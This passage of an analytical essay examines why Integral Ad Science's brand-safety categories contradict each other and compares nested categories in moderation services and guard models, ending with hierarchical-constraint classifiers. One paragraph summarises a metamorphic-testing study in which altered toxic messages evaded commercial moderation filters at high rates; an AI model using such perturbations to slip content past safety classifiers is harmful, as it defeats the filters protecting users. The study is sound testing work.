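None of this proves that two engines produced the labels in the study. The 2017 account was about seven years old by then, and IAS may have since moved the standard categories onto the semantic engine. One passage in the 2021 annual report presents "standard control" of hate speech, violence and offensive language as a tier of the same system that offers the 300 or so contextual categories. The separate settings are also weak evidence, because buying software keeps old lists in use. For example, Google's format has a separate DoubleVerify label for swimsuits, although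 DoubleVerify elsewhere puts swimsuits inside its single adult category.

The publishers' tags provide better evidence. On The Globe and Mail's site, the IAS data had its own code format, gave only an overall verdict, and sat under a key called "ias_admants", evidently named after ADmantX. So what looks like ADmantX's own data was still in use nearly five years after the purchase. Of the 1,666 articles with IAS data, 312 had ratings from one group and not the other. A model that scores every category in one pass would normally return ratings for all of them or none. Publishers' settings could also cause such gaps, but the gaps would then cluster on particular sites, and the study's data could show whether they do.

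The segments have also had at least one input of their own. Integral Ad Science (2025) announced in *IAS Enhancements to Context Control Avoidance* that this product would stop using "limited input" from the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the reliability of news outlets.

The documents therefore show that the two groups have different histories and that the segments run on a semantic engine. The standard categories probably still ran on something else in 2024, but this is an inference.

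### What "medium" means in each line

Under "Adult", "medium" is a single level of risk. Segments can be cumulative, and in that case a "medium" segment also includes high-risk pages, while an "Adult" segment with no level specified covers every level.

If publishers' tags follow this scheme, a pornographic page should carry three codes (plain, medium and high) and a mildly suggestive page only the plain one, so a researcher has to infer the level from the combination. Smith and colleagues don't describe how they did this. If they read a cumulative "medium" as a single level, some articles they list as having two different levels may have labels that agree, since "high" under "Adult" is compatible with a "medium" segment. The 11 medium-risk flags under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" alone could also include high-risk content.

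Low risk is even harder to interpret. For each standard category, Google's format offers only two settings, "high" and "high and moderate", so an advertiser who buys this way can't avoid a page for being low risk. If "moderate" there means "medium" in the tags, most of the 119 low-risk conflicts between "Adult" and "Sexual Content" would never affect a bid under these settings. But that match is uncertain, because in 2017 the company's three grades of risk were moderate, high and very high, which could correspond to low, medium and high in the tags.

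Ignoring low-risk flags avoids both problems. That leaves 36 conflicts between "Adult" and "Sexual Content" and 14 between the drug categories. Both categories flagged 24 articles in the first pair and two in the second, so these articles can add at most that many agreements. The contradiction rate is then at least 36/60, or 60%, for the first pair and at least 14/16, or 88%, for the second, though the drug figure is based on very few articles. Even if every low-risk code went missing, or IAS doesn't regard "low" as unsafe, most of the remaining flagged articles still have opposite labels.

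### Rival explanations

Each way of building or reading the system should leave its own pattern in the labels.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Two engines under one brand | Related categories agree less across the product lines than within one line |
| One model with an independent output per category | Related labels mostly agree, and a text that misleads one output tends to mislead the other |
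| Different training labels | Conflicts gather on particular kinds of story and recur at every rating |
| Different thresholds | Conflicts run one way, and most articles flagged under the stricter category also have the other flag |
| Ratings computed at different times | Conflicts gather on new or edited pages and disappear after re-rating |
| Keyword rules beside a language model | Harmless pages with a trigger word get a flag in only one category |
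| Decoding errors by the researchers | Conflicts run one way if the key lacks a code, and look random if it mistranslates one |

Several of these can be true together. Two engines, for instance, would almost certainly have different training labels and thresholds.

Unequal thresholds fit the conflicts between "Adult" and "Sexual Content" well, because at least 147 run one way and at most eight the other. Other pairs seem to have the same imbalance. Smith and colleagues' list of IAS categories with more than 100 flags includes "Hate speech" and "Offensive Language" but not their counterparts, "Incitement of Hatred" and "Obscenities". In all four pairs for which there is any information, the standard category flags more articles than the segment. This looks more like a difference between whole product lines than an accident in one category. A team that tuned both lines together would probably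 not have let "Sexual Content", nominally the broader category, flag so much less than "Adult". But the same imbalance would appear if the tags left out the codes for low-risk segments.

Different thresholds alone can't explain the drug results, because the category with more flags still misses 11 of the 13 articles flagged under the other. The results are also hard to reconcile with a single model that has one output per category. Its outputs would share most of their computation, so a misleading text should tend to raise both drug scores, yet only "Drugs" flags the Samsung article. A single model could still produce this result if engineers trained its two drug outputs on very different examples.

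The sexual content conflicts are slight evidence that the two categories had different training labels. Of the 36 at medium or high risk, 12 are about sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape. Annotators for one category may have treated such reporting as adult content, while those for the other followed GARM's framework and treated it as crime. If so, these articles should usually be flagged in the "Crime" segment too. The paper doesn't report whether they are, but the data would show it. A third may also be the normal share of such stories among news articles with sexual content.

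Keyword rules might explain the strangest errors, such as the flags on the Samsung article and the Arizona highway plans. If a keyword triggered the Samsung flag, it probably wasn't an obvious drug word, because Smith's team would have spotted it. It may have been in the links around the article, which IAS used as evidence in 2017, but this is speculation.

The drug counts are also some evidence that IAS does not use a simple word list for "Drugs". Only three of the 14 conflicts at medium or high risk were flagged under "Drugs", and one of those is the Samsung article. Three of the other 13 mention hard drugs. At most two of these can have been flagged under "Drugs", so IAS must have rated at least one of them safe in that category. A filter that searched for words for hard drugs should have flagged it.

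Timing could matter for this sample, because the crawler collected recent news and a new address can take up to 24 hours to get a rating. Edits to the articles are a poor explanation for the drug conflicts. There were 44 conflicts among 46 flagged articles, so nearly every article would have had to gain or lose its drug content between the two ratings. A delay in one line is more plausible, since that line might still show the default "safe" after the other has flagged the page. The team excluded articles whose segment list had no rating at all, but a partly filled list would have passed this check. Delays would also have to occur in both lines, because the drug conflicts run in both directions.

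Decoding errors are possible, but one code can be checked. A sample row in the paper's appendix shows a CNN article with a medium "Adult" rating and the code 1509973, which means medium-risk sexual content in the context of video games in Quantcast's glossary. The two ratings are consistent, so the code probably means the same in publishers' tags as it does to advertisers. The other segment-style codes printed in the paper can't be checked this way because they begin with 300, unlike those in the glossary, but they are within one of the two number ranges that Google accepts for IAS's custom segments.

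A missing code can't explain the 11 articles flagged only under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", since those flags depend on a code being present. A mistranslated code could explain them, but at least one of the 11 mentions a hard drug, so the translation was not wrong every time. Publishers can rename the keys under which IAS data appears, according to Prebid's *Integral Ad Science(IAS) Real Time Data Module*, a guide to software that publishers use for ad auctions. A renamed list would look like a missing one. Since the team left out articles with missing ratings, renaming should have reduced the sample without creating conflicts.

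IAS most likely built and tuned the two lines separately, and missing low-risk codes may have inflated the number of conflicts. Most of the support for this explanation comes from the documents. The counts fit it, but they would also fit a single model with outputs trained on different labels.

### Comparing pairs within and across the lines

The easiest test needs only the study's processed data, with no new ratings. IAS's description of "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" covers alcohol and tobacco in any context, so an article flagged under "Alcohol" or "Smoking" should also be flagged there. Both rules come from the same description and lead to the same category, but only the "Alcohol" rule links labels from different product lines, because "Alcohol" is a standard category and "Smoking" is a segment.

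If the split between the lines causes the conflicts, IAS should break the "Alcohol" rule much more often than the "Smoking" rule. If "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" misses a lot, or its low-risk code is absent from the tags, IAS should break both rules about equally often. Roughly 20 articles under each rule would give about an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% violation rate from a 50% rate.

Only 13 of the articles with both kinds of rating have a flag under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". If "Alcohol" and "Smoking" each have many more flags than that, IAS will break both rules nearly every time, and the comparison can't reveal a difference between the product lines. It would still show that the segment conflicts with its description even within its own product line, which two engines alone would not explain.

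The same data could show whether conflicts are concentrated on a few sites. If one publisher's tags never contain a "Sexual Content" code, even on pages about pornography, the problem is probably in the tags or the key.

### Changing the text

Controlled tests require pages whose text the tester can change. Outsiders can't submit text to IAS through the tags, but a publisher that already receives IAS ratings could post test pages and read the labels. Smith's team has worked with such a publisher.

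Suppose the publisher posts two copies of a concert review, identical except that the fans are "in raptures" in one and "in ecstasy" in the other. This difference should not change either label. If "Drugs" flags the second copy and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" does not, the standard "Drugs" category depends more on individual words than the other category does. Each copy needs its own address because IAS stores ratings by address, and the tester should assign the addresses at random in case they affect the rating. Posting several unchanged copies also helps show how often identical text gets different labels.

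A graded series of articles works better than changing a single word. Most pages are far from a threshold and the tags show labels, not scores, so a one-word change will usually have no visible effect. For a graded series, the tester writes ten versions of an article, the first with no mention of drugs and each later one with one more sentence about them, and records the version at which each label turns unsafe. If the categories differ only in their thresholds, the same label should turn unsafe first in every series, whether the added sentences are about cocaine, cannabis or a police raid. If the order changes with the subject, the categories respond to different things.

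A tester can also reverse the experiment by paraphrasing an article that IAS has flagged to remove the obvious drug words. Human readers then confirm that the meaning is the same. The flag should disappear if it depends on keywords, but should usually remain if it depends on meaning.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any text, only how a known change to the text should affect the output. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to moderation software, using eleven kinds of change that left a toxic message toxic to a human reader, such as altering characters or surrounding the message with harmless text. The altered messages got past Google's software up to 83.9% of the time, Baidu's up to 51% and Huawei's up to 82.5%, depending on the kind of change and content. Those tests measured how easily users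 could evade a filter. To learn about design, a tester would make the same changes and record which of two related labels changes.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies a similar idea to tasks where nobody can supply the right answers. It describes a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after a felony was added to the defendant's criminal record. At least one answer in each pair must be wrong, even if no one knows which. The rule that a page flagged under "Adult" should also be flagged under "Sexual Content" is a check of this kind, but it compares two labels on a single text. The bail example suggests also checking that adding a paragraph about a heroin seizure to an article never changes a drug label from unsafe to safe.

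Passing such checks proves little, because a classifier that labels every page safe passes them all. The checks are useful here mainly when the two lines fail different ones.

### Looking for different inputs

Two engines may read different parts of a page. In 2017, IAS used links and metadata for the standard categories, while its descriptions of the semantic engine focus on understanding text. A publisher could test for this difference by putting drug-related words only in a page's links, only in its metadata, or only in the last paragraph of a very long article. If one line responds to the links and the other never does, they process the page differently, regardless of their training labels and thresholds. That result would be stronger evidence for separate systems than any number of conflicts on ordinary articles.

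The product lines may also differ in the languages they support. According to an undated Integral Ad Science announcement, Context Control supports 29 languages, while according to the 2021 annual report, the company's products as a whole support more than 40. These figures may come from different years. But if there are still languages that only one line supports, pages in those languages should have ratings only from that line.

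Changes that IAS makes to one product can also serve as experiments. A publisher that had saved both kinds of rating for the same unchanged pages before and after IAS dropped the Global Disinformation Index could check whether only the segments changed. The index probably affected very few drug or sexual content labels, so a larger update would be more informative.

### Re-rating and human labels

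A researcher could test the timing explanation by saving each article's text and then reading both labels repeatedly, for example after one hour, one day and one week. Conflicts caused by a delay should disappear within about a day if the text stays the same, while conflicts caused by edits should appear mainly on pages whose text has changed since it was saved. If nearly all conflicts on unchanged pages last a week, timing is not the cause. Smith and colleagues report only a single crawl, so their data can't show whether conflicts persist.

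Human labels could help show whether the contradictions come from IAS's category definitions or from how its system applies them. Annotators would apply IAS's published description of each category separately, without seeing IAS's ratings or each other's answers. The sample should include articles that IAS labeled safe in both categories. If careful annotators also give many of the articles opposite labels in the two categories, the definitions are responsible. If they mostly give matching labels, IAS's labels for at least one category don't follow its description.

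The annotators' labels would also show whether the two IAS categories are wrong about the same articles. Suppose each wrongly flags 2% of harmless articles. If the errors were independent, about four in 10,000 harmless articles would receive both flags. An overlap of 100 in 10,000 would suggest something shared, such as a common model or similar training data. An overlap close to four would favor separate systems, although a single model could also produce it if its outputs were trained on very different examples. Estimating such small rates takes thousands of labeled articles, or a sample chosen to include many difficult ones.

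### What outputs can't reveal

Even good tests can't fully identify a design, because different designs could produce the same labels. "Two engines" might share a crawler, the code that extracts an article's text and even a language model, and differ only in the last step. A single model might have separate outputs trained on data that never overlapped. Whether to call either arrangement one classifier or two is partly a matter of definition.

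IAS's descriptions of its technology come mostly from press releases and investor reports, where the company has little reason to mention that an old system is still running. A short technical statement from IAS giving the model and date behind each rating would reveal more about how the system is built than most of these experiments.

IAS might even have replaced both systems before the study without removing the contradictions. Advertisers build campaigns around existing categories and may complain if a category starts blocking different pages. A cautious engineering team could therefore train a single new model to reproduce the old "Adult" labels in one output and the old "Sexual Content" labels in the other. That model would copy the disagreements between the two systems, and someone who saw only its labels would probably conclude that both old systems were still running.

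## Overlapping categories in moderation services and guard models

The conditions that let IAS's labels conflict also exist outside advertising. Moderation services, which websites, app makers and social networks use to screen what people post, also rate each text or image under many related categories. Some arrange these categories in a hierarchy, where a parent such as "harassment" contains a narrower subcategory such as "harassment/threatening". If everything that meets the subcategory's definition also meets the parent's, flagging content under the subcategory but not the parent is a strict violation.

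These services are much easier to check than IAS, because a customer can submit any text and read the labels that come back.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI runs a free moderation service for text and images. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, lists six parent categories and seven subcategories. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each.

| Parent | Subcategory | What sets the subcategory apart |
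|---|---|---|
| "harassment" | "harassment/threatening" | violence or serious harm |
| "hate" | "hate/threatening" | violence or serious harm to the targeted group |
| "illicit" | "illicit/violent" | references to violence or getting a weapon |
| "self-harm" | "self-harm/intent" | the writer is doing it or intends to |
| "self-harm" | "self-harm/instructions" | encouragement, advice or instructions |
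| "sexual" | "sexual/minors" | a person under 18 |
| "violence" | "violence/graphic" | graphic detail |

Most of these subcategories fall entirely within their parent category. For example, "harassment/threatening" is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so anything that fits it also fits "harassment". "Self-harm/intent" is less clear. Its parent, "self-harm", covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a person who writes that they intend to hurt themselves arguably does none of these. A classifier could therefore be right to label that message "self-harm/intent" but not "self-harm".

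The guide doesn't guarantee that content flagged under a subcategory is also flagged under its parent category. A developer who blocks only content flagged as "harassment" would therefore miss a threat flagged only under the subcategory. A developer who uses the summary label avoids this problem, because OpenAI defines that label as unsafe whenever any category is flagged.

The service rates images under "sexual" but not under "sexual/minors", which works only on text. According to the guide, an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in every text-only category. A 0 for "sexual/minors" therefore means that the model did not check the image, and a developer could dangerously misread it as "no minors in this picture".

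The guide also includes a sample result for a frame from a war film. The model gives "violence" 0.86 and "violence/graphic" 0.38, and flags only the first, which the definitions allow. But it gives "harassment/threatening" 0.0022 and "harassment" only 0.0012. If these scores are probabilities, they are inconsistent, because threatening harassment can't be more likely than harassment in general. The error has no practical effect, since both scores are tiny and neither category applies to images (according to the guide, both should be zero). But the example shows that the model version that produced it did not prevent a subcategory's score from exceeding its parent's.

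The service is still available, and the latest edition of OpenAI's guide shows developers how to request moderation scores alongside an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How OpenAI trained the original subcategories

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the first system in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They divided content into five top-level categories and graded three of them by severity. For sexual content, S3 meant content involving minors, S2 other acts that might be illegal, S1 legal erotic content, and S0 harmless material such as sex education. They tried to make the grades mutually exclusive. An annotator who chose S3 therefore also labeled the text as undesired sexual content, so annotators who followed the scheme could hardly contradict themselves.

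The model made eight separate yes-or-no predictions rather than outputting these grades. There was one for each of the five parents and one for each of the three most severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence). All eight used the same underlying language model, but each had its own "head", a small network that turned the shared computation into one score. The team found that separate heads were better than a joint output layer at "avoiding interference between categories". This helps when the categories are unrelated, but some interference between a parent and its subcategory would be useful.

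When the team tested the model before release, the word "black" could raise both the hate and violence scores, even in a harmless sentence about cats. The "#" symbol raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. So a single model can make some errors that affect several categories and others that come from one category's training data. IAS flagged the Samsung article in only one of its two drug categories, which is therefore weaker evidence against IAS using a single model than it might seem.

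Markov and colleagues also checked their annotators' work separately for each category. Because unsafe texts are rare, they used F1 instead of raw agreement, on a sample rich in unsafe texts. This is a sound way to judge one category, but it only compares annotators' labels with auditors' and doesn't test whether a parent category's labels are consistent with its subcategory's.

Even the definitions did not always place a subcategory within its parent category. OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), the notes to a public test set, limited "violence" to content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering, while "violence/graphic" covered extremely graphic depictions. On a literal reading, a gruesome but disapproving war report could fit "violence/graphic" but not "violence". The current definition of "violence"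 includes any depiction of violence, which closes this gap.

OpenAI replaced the system in September 2024 with a model built on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says the new model accepts images, adds the two "illicit" categories, and produces scores that better represent the probability of a violation. The announcement doesn't say whether the categories still have separate heads.

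OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the new model's area under the precision-recall curve for each category, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Every subcategory scores lower than its parent. "Harassment" gets 0.83 and "harassment/threatening" 0.64, while "sexual" gets 0.95 and "sexual/minors" 0.87. Part of the gap may be due to rarity, because this measure tends to be lower for rare categories. The figures can't show how often the labels contradict each other, because each figure covers only one category.

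### What noise could do to nested categories

The 2022 paper gives the share of randomly chosen user texts in each category. With these shares, the model of two noisy scores used earlier for IAS can estimate how often a subcategory flag would appear without its parent flag by chance. The calculation sets each threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of texts as the annotators did.

| Pair | Parent's share | Subcategory's share | Missing parent flags, $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.95$ |
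|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sexual" and "sexual/minors" | 1.49% | 0.24% | 31% | 10% | 2% |
| "hate" and "hate/threatening" | 0.17% | 0.03% | 49% | 21% | 6% |
| "violence" and "violence/graphic" | 0.48% | 0.25% | 57% | 35% | 19% |

The violence pair does worst because about half of the violent texts were also graphic. The parent's threshold is therefore only slightly lower than the subcategory's, and a small error can make the two labels contradict each other. In the sexual pair, the parent is six times as common as the subcategory, so most texts that pass the subcategory's higher threshold easily pass the parent's lower one.

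These percentages are illustrations, not estimates of OpenAI's error rate. The real correlations and thresholds are unknown, and, as with IAS, the model probably exaggerates contradictions on extreme texts. But the percentages show that violations can occur even with good scores and perfectly nested definitions.

### Amazon's parent labels

Amazon Rekognition, an AWS service, moderates images and video. Its moderation labels have three levels, and AWS returns each label with its level and its parent's name. A customer who receives only the narrower label can therefore add the missing parent without further analysis. AWS doesn't guarantee in its description of the parent field that the parent will also appear as a separate label.

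In a sample Rekognition result from AWS, which uses an older list of categories, "Sexual Activity" and its parent "Explicit Nudity" have exactly the same confidence, 99.24723052978516%. Two independent scores would almost never match to that many digits, so one was probably copied from the other. One sample can't show that Rekognition always does this, but if it does, any single cut-off keeps both labels or drops both, so they can't contradict each other.

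AWS states outright that a different feature, which names ordinary objects in pictures, returns every ancestor of a label. A photo labeled "Car" therefore also gets "Vehicle" and "Transportation".

Amazon has also changed which categories can conflict. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* describes a 2024 update that merged the top-level categories "Drugs" and "Tobacco", so a picture of a cigarette can no longer get opposite labels under the two. The update also split "Suggestive" into one category for swimwear or underwear and another for non-explicit nudity and kissing, so a swimsuit no longer has to be either labeled as adult content or left unlabeled. Customers had to revise any software that relied on the old names.

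### Google's SafeSearch and Jigsaw's Perspective

Google's SafeSearch, a paid service for images, has five categories. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) lists them as adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy, each with a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It is unclear from the names how "adult" relates to "racy". If "racy" includes everything sexual, an image that is very likely adult should be very likely racy too. If "racy" includes only images that don't qualify as "adult", a good classifier should give the two categories opposite labels. Google's ad-buying software avoids this ambiguity for web pages by defining "Suggestive" to include every adult page.

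Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for "toxicity" and for narrower attributes, including "severe toxicity". Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

The name suggests that severe toxicity should be a subset of toxicity. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw gave each Perspective attribute only a one-sentence definition and never explained how the attributes relate to toxicity as a whole, so there is no basis for guaranteeing that the two scores will be consistent. A guide from Discourse, which makes forum software, describes "severe toxicity" as the same algorithm trained to recognize very toxic examples, and has forum owners choose one version or the other. The forum then sees only one score, so Perspective can't give it contradictory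 results for the two categories.

Customers who use both scores may see a contradiction where there is none. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores as if half of all comments were toxic. If it scaled "severe toxicity" in the same way, a higher score for the rarer attribute doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability. Suppose 10% of a forum's comments are toxic and 1% severely toxic. A toxicity score of 0.6 then corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a severe toxicity score of 0.8 to about 4%, so the probabilities are consistent even though the scores look contradictory. This explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's newer scores, since the company presents them as calibrated probabilities.

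### Models that follow a written policy

A guard model is a language model that classifies a text, often a message to or from a chatbot, as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) distinguishes models with built-in categories, such as Llama Guard, from the company's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy the user writes in the prompt. Users can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it themselves.

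Someone with two overlapping policies can submit them separately or together. If they are separate, the model judges the text under "harassment" without seeing the definition of "threats", and vice versa. Only the text links the two verdicts, much as when each category has its own score and threshold.

A joint request includes both definitions, so the model can infer that a threat is also harassment. Because the model generates its answer one token at a time, the second label can also depend on the first. This should make contradictions rarer, although the method doesn't rule them out. It can also spread mistakes. If the model wrongly labels a joke as a threat, that label may lead it to label the joke as harassment too, and both labels will be wrong even though they agree.

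Joint requests also reduce accuracy somewhat. The user guide reports "small but meaningful degradations" as policies are added. It advises keeping each policy short and stating which one takes precedence if they conflict.

A rule of that kind works well if the platform takes only one action per text, but it is less suitable for an audit. One of the guide's answer formats has room for only one category, so if a message breaks both policies, the answer includes only one of them. An auditor who treated the missing category as "safe" would count a contradiction that the model never made. The same mistake is possible when a code is missing from one of IAS's lists.

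The guide's example policy on spam, by contrast, is designed to produce opposite labels. It has one label for whether a text is spam and another for whether its writer is asking for spam. A request to write a sales message with ten links is correctly labeled safe on the first and unsafe on the second, because the request asks for spam but is not spam itself.

OpenAI's ready-made policies are applied separately. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies written as prompts, and OpenAI tells developers to pick the one that best matches the risk and submit it with the text. A developer who runs several of them gets several unconnected verdicts.

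Filtering texts before they reach the guard model can also create conflicts in large systems. The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard recommends that a smaller classifier first pick out the texts worth checking, as OpenAI does internally, because the guard model is slow and expensive. If a platform uses a different filter for each policy, the guard model may check a text under one policy, while the text counts as "safe" by default under another because that policy's filter did not select it.

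### When every verdict has to be right

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests models on requests that each contain several policies. A model gets credit for a text only if its verdict is right under every policy.

The table shows the share of texts on which every verdict was right, for the safeguard models and the general models OpenAI made them from.

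| Size | General model (gpt-oss) | Safeguard version (gpt-oss-safeguard) |
|---|---|---|
| 120b (larger) | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20b (smaller) | 32.1% | 43.6% |

Training in applying policies therefore added 11 to 14 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got 43.2% of the texts fully right, and the company's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, got 52.2%.

These scores look poor partly because the test is strict, requiring a correct verdict on every policy. If a model is right on each of $k$ policies with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole text right with probability $q^k$. A result of 46.3% would then require 86% accuracy per verdict with five policies, 93% with ten and 96% with twenty. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies. Errors tend to cluster on difficult texts, which would make the accuracy per verdict lower than these figures.

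The test measures correctness, and contradiction is only one way to fail it. For example, if the "threats" policy falls within the "harassment" policy, a model that flags a harmless joke under both fails without contradicting itself, while a model that flags it only under "threats" fails and contradicts itself. If the reference labels are consistent, every contradiction makes the model fail on that text, so gpt-oss-safeguard-120b contradicted itself on at most 53.7% of the texts, and possibly on none. OpenAI could narrow this range from its existing results by counting the failed texts on which the verdicts broke a containment rule.

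### Audits, and the missing count

In *Lost in Moderation*, the largest recent audit of moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They used four datasets of hate speech and related texts to measure how often the services missed hate speech or flagged harmless speech, and for which groups of people. They compared each service's results with human labels but did not compare its categories with one another.

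They found that the services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Like "breast" in the earlier example, such a word can make the labels in several categories consistent but wrong.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. An auditor counting contradictions therefore has to collect the parent and subcategory labels at the same time, or they could mistake the effect of an update for a contradiction.

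OpenAI's published evaluations don't report how often the moderation service flags a subcategory but not its parent. Anyone could measure this, because the service is free and the test needs no human labels. An auditor would submit a large set of texts and calculate the conditional violation rate, which here is the share of subcategory flags without a parent flag.

The main obstacle is that threatening hate is rare. With 200 flagged texts and a true violation rate of 5%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Finding 200 texts with threatening hate would take about 670,000 random texts at the rate in OpenAI's 2022 traffic. OpenAI's 2022 team found such texts 22 times as often by using the model to help choose what to label, which would cut the number to about 30,000. But their method deliberately included texts with uncertain model scores, and such a sample would probably overstate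 the violation rate.

Researchers could start with two public datasets. OpenAI's 2022 test set has human labels for both parent categories and subcategories, so researchers could also use it to check which of two contradictory labels was wrong. According to its notes, a missing label means "unknown", so auditors cannot count it as safe. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. If these include both "toxicity" and "severe toxicity" scores, researchers will still be able to compare the two after Perspective closes.

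## Making labels consistent, and what it costs

An advertiser who gets opposite labels for an article still has to decide whether to bid on it. The simplest remedy is to combine the two labels into one decision without changing the classifier.

### Blocking on either flag or on both

An advertiser can avoid an article if either category flags it (the either-or rule), or only if both do (the both-required rule). For "Adult" and "Sexual Content", the either-or rule removes 179 articles from Smith and colleagues' sample, about 13% of those with both kinds of IAS rating. The both-required rule removes 24, or about 2%. For the two drug categories, the either-or rule removes 46 articles and the both-required rule removes two.

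The either-or rule blocks ads on all 12 articles about sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape that IAS rated safe in one category, but it also blocks them on the article about highway plans in Arizona. The both-required rule allows ads on all 13. The either-or rule also blocks ads on the three articles that mention hard drugs and on the harmless Samsung story, while the both-required rule allows ads on all four.

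To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose the advertiser wants to avoid 500 of 10,000 articles. Each of the two categories correctly flags 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Unsuitable articles missed | Harmless articles blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One category alone | 100 | 190 |
| Either-or | 20 | 376 |
| Both-required | 180 | 4 |

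The differences would be smaller in practice, because both classifiers process the same text and their errors overlap. If the errors in the two categories always coincided, all three rows would be identical.

Publishers do better under the both-required rule. In the IAS data, an advertiser who switches from that rule to the either-or rule stops bidding on another 155 articles. The publisher can still sell the space to someone else, but the price tends to fall when there are fewer bidders. Many advertisers would probably still accept the stricter either-or rule. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 decision makers at companies with large advertising budgets, who said they would pay nearly 50% more for a guarantee that their ads appear only beside safe content.

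A compromise is to avoid an article if both categories flag it or if either flag is above low risk. This removes 60 articles for the first pair and 16 for the drug pair. It accepts the 119 articles with a single low-risk flag under "Adult" or "Sexual Content" and still blocks the 12 articles on sexual violence. Unfortunately, it also blocks the highway plans, which IAS rated medium risk.

Advertisers may not be able to choose freely among these rules. Ad-buying software skips a page that falls in any avoided category, so an advertiser who selects two categories gets the either-or rule. The other rules need software that compares labels before acting on them. Publishers who receive the ratings in their own tags could write one of these other rules for the ads they sell directly.

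### Building the rule into the classifier

None of this would be necessary if the labels followed the published wording, under which all "Adult" content is also "Sexual Content". The either-or rule would then block the same articles as "Sexual Content" alone, and the both-required rule would block the same articles as "Adult" alone.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, describe a neural network that can't break such a rule. The lower part of the network computes a raw score $h$ for every category in the usual way. A final layer then replaces each parent's score with the highest score among the parent and its subcategories:

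$$s_{\text{parent}} = \max(h_{\text{parent}},\; h_{\text{sub}_1},\; h_{\text{sub}_2},\; \ldots).$$

Suppose an article's raw scores are 0.7 for "Adult" and 0.4 for "Sexual Content". The final layer leaves "Adult" at 0.7 and raises "Sexual Content" to 0.7. If both categories share a threshold, the article gets both flags at 0.5 and neither at 0.8, and no shared threshold can flag it under "Adult" alone. An article can still be flagged under "Sexual Content" alone, as it should be. For example, raw scores of 0.2 for "Adult" and 0.6 for "Sexual Content" pass through the layer unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only "Sexual Content".

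Separate thresholds can break the guarantee. If the threshold is 0.5 for "Adult" and 0.8 for "Sexual Content", the article with two final scores of 0.7 is unsafe under "Adult" and safe under "Sexual Content", which is the very contradiction the layer was meant to prevent. The guarantee survives if the parent's threshold is no higher than the subcategory's, because then

$$s_{\text{parent}} \ge s_{\text{sub}} \ge t_{\text{sub}} \ge t_{\text{parent}}$$

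for every article that the subcategory flags. This is a real concern for a provider like IAS, whose labels look as if "Sexual Content" has the stricter threshold. A provider that wants to keep such thresholds can apply the maximum to the labels instead of the scores, by flagging the parent whenever it flags a subcategory.

The final layer also complicates training. For example, a sex-education article belongs in "Sexual Content" but not in "Adult". If its raw scores are 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, the layer raises "Sexual Content" to 0.3, which is still too low. Ordinary training would raise it further by increasing the raw "Adult" score, where the 0.3 came from, and would leave the raw "Sexual Content" score unchanged. The network would gradually learn to classify sex education as adult content.

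Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz fix this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Let $y_{\text{sub}}$ be 1 if the article really belongs in the subcategory and 0 if it doesn't. For an article that belongs in the parent category, the parent's part of the loss becomes

$$-\ln\big(\max(h_{\text{parent}},\; y_{\text{sub}}\,h_{\text{sub}})\big).$$

The "Adult" score now drops out of this term for the sex-education article, and training lowers "Adult" and raises "Sexual Content". Without the change, the problem gets worse as the hierarchy gets deeper. If a wrong category has ten correct ancestors, ordinary training lowers its score only when that score is above 0.91.

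In an artificial test with nine overlapping categories, the network scored 0.974 out of 1 with the new loss and 0.938 with the ordinary one. It also beat four earlier systems on 20 standard benchmarks, so consistency did not reduce accuracy in those tests.

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, a 2021 follow-up, extended the method from hierarchies to other logical rules. *GHiML*, a November 2026 paper on classifying seabed images, still uses the 2020 layer and loss, and calls the method the predominant framework for this kind of problem.

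### Penalties, chains and corrections

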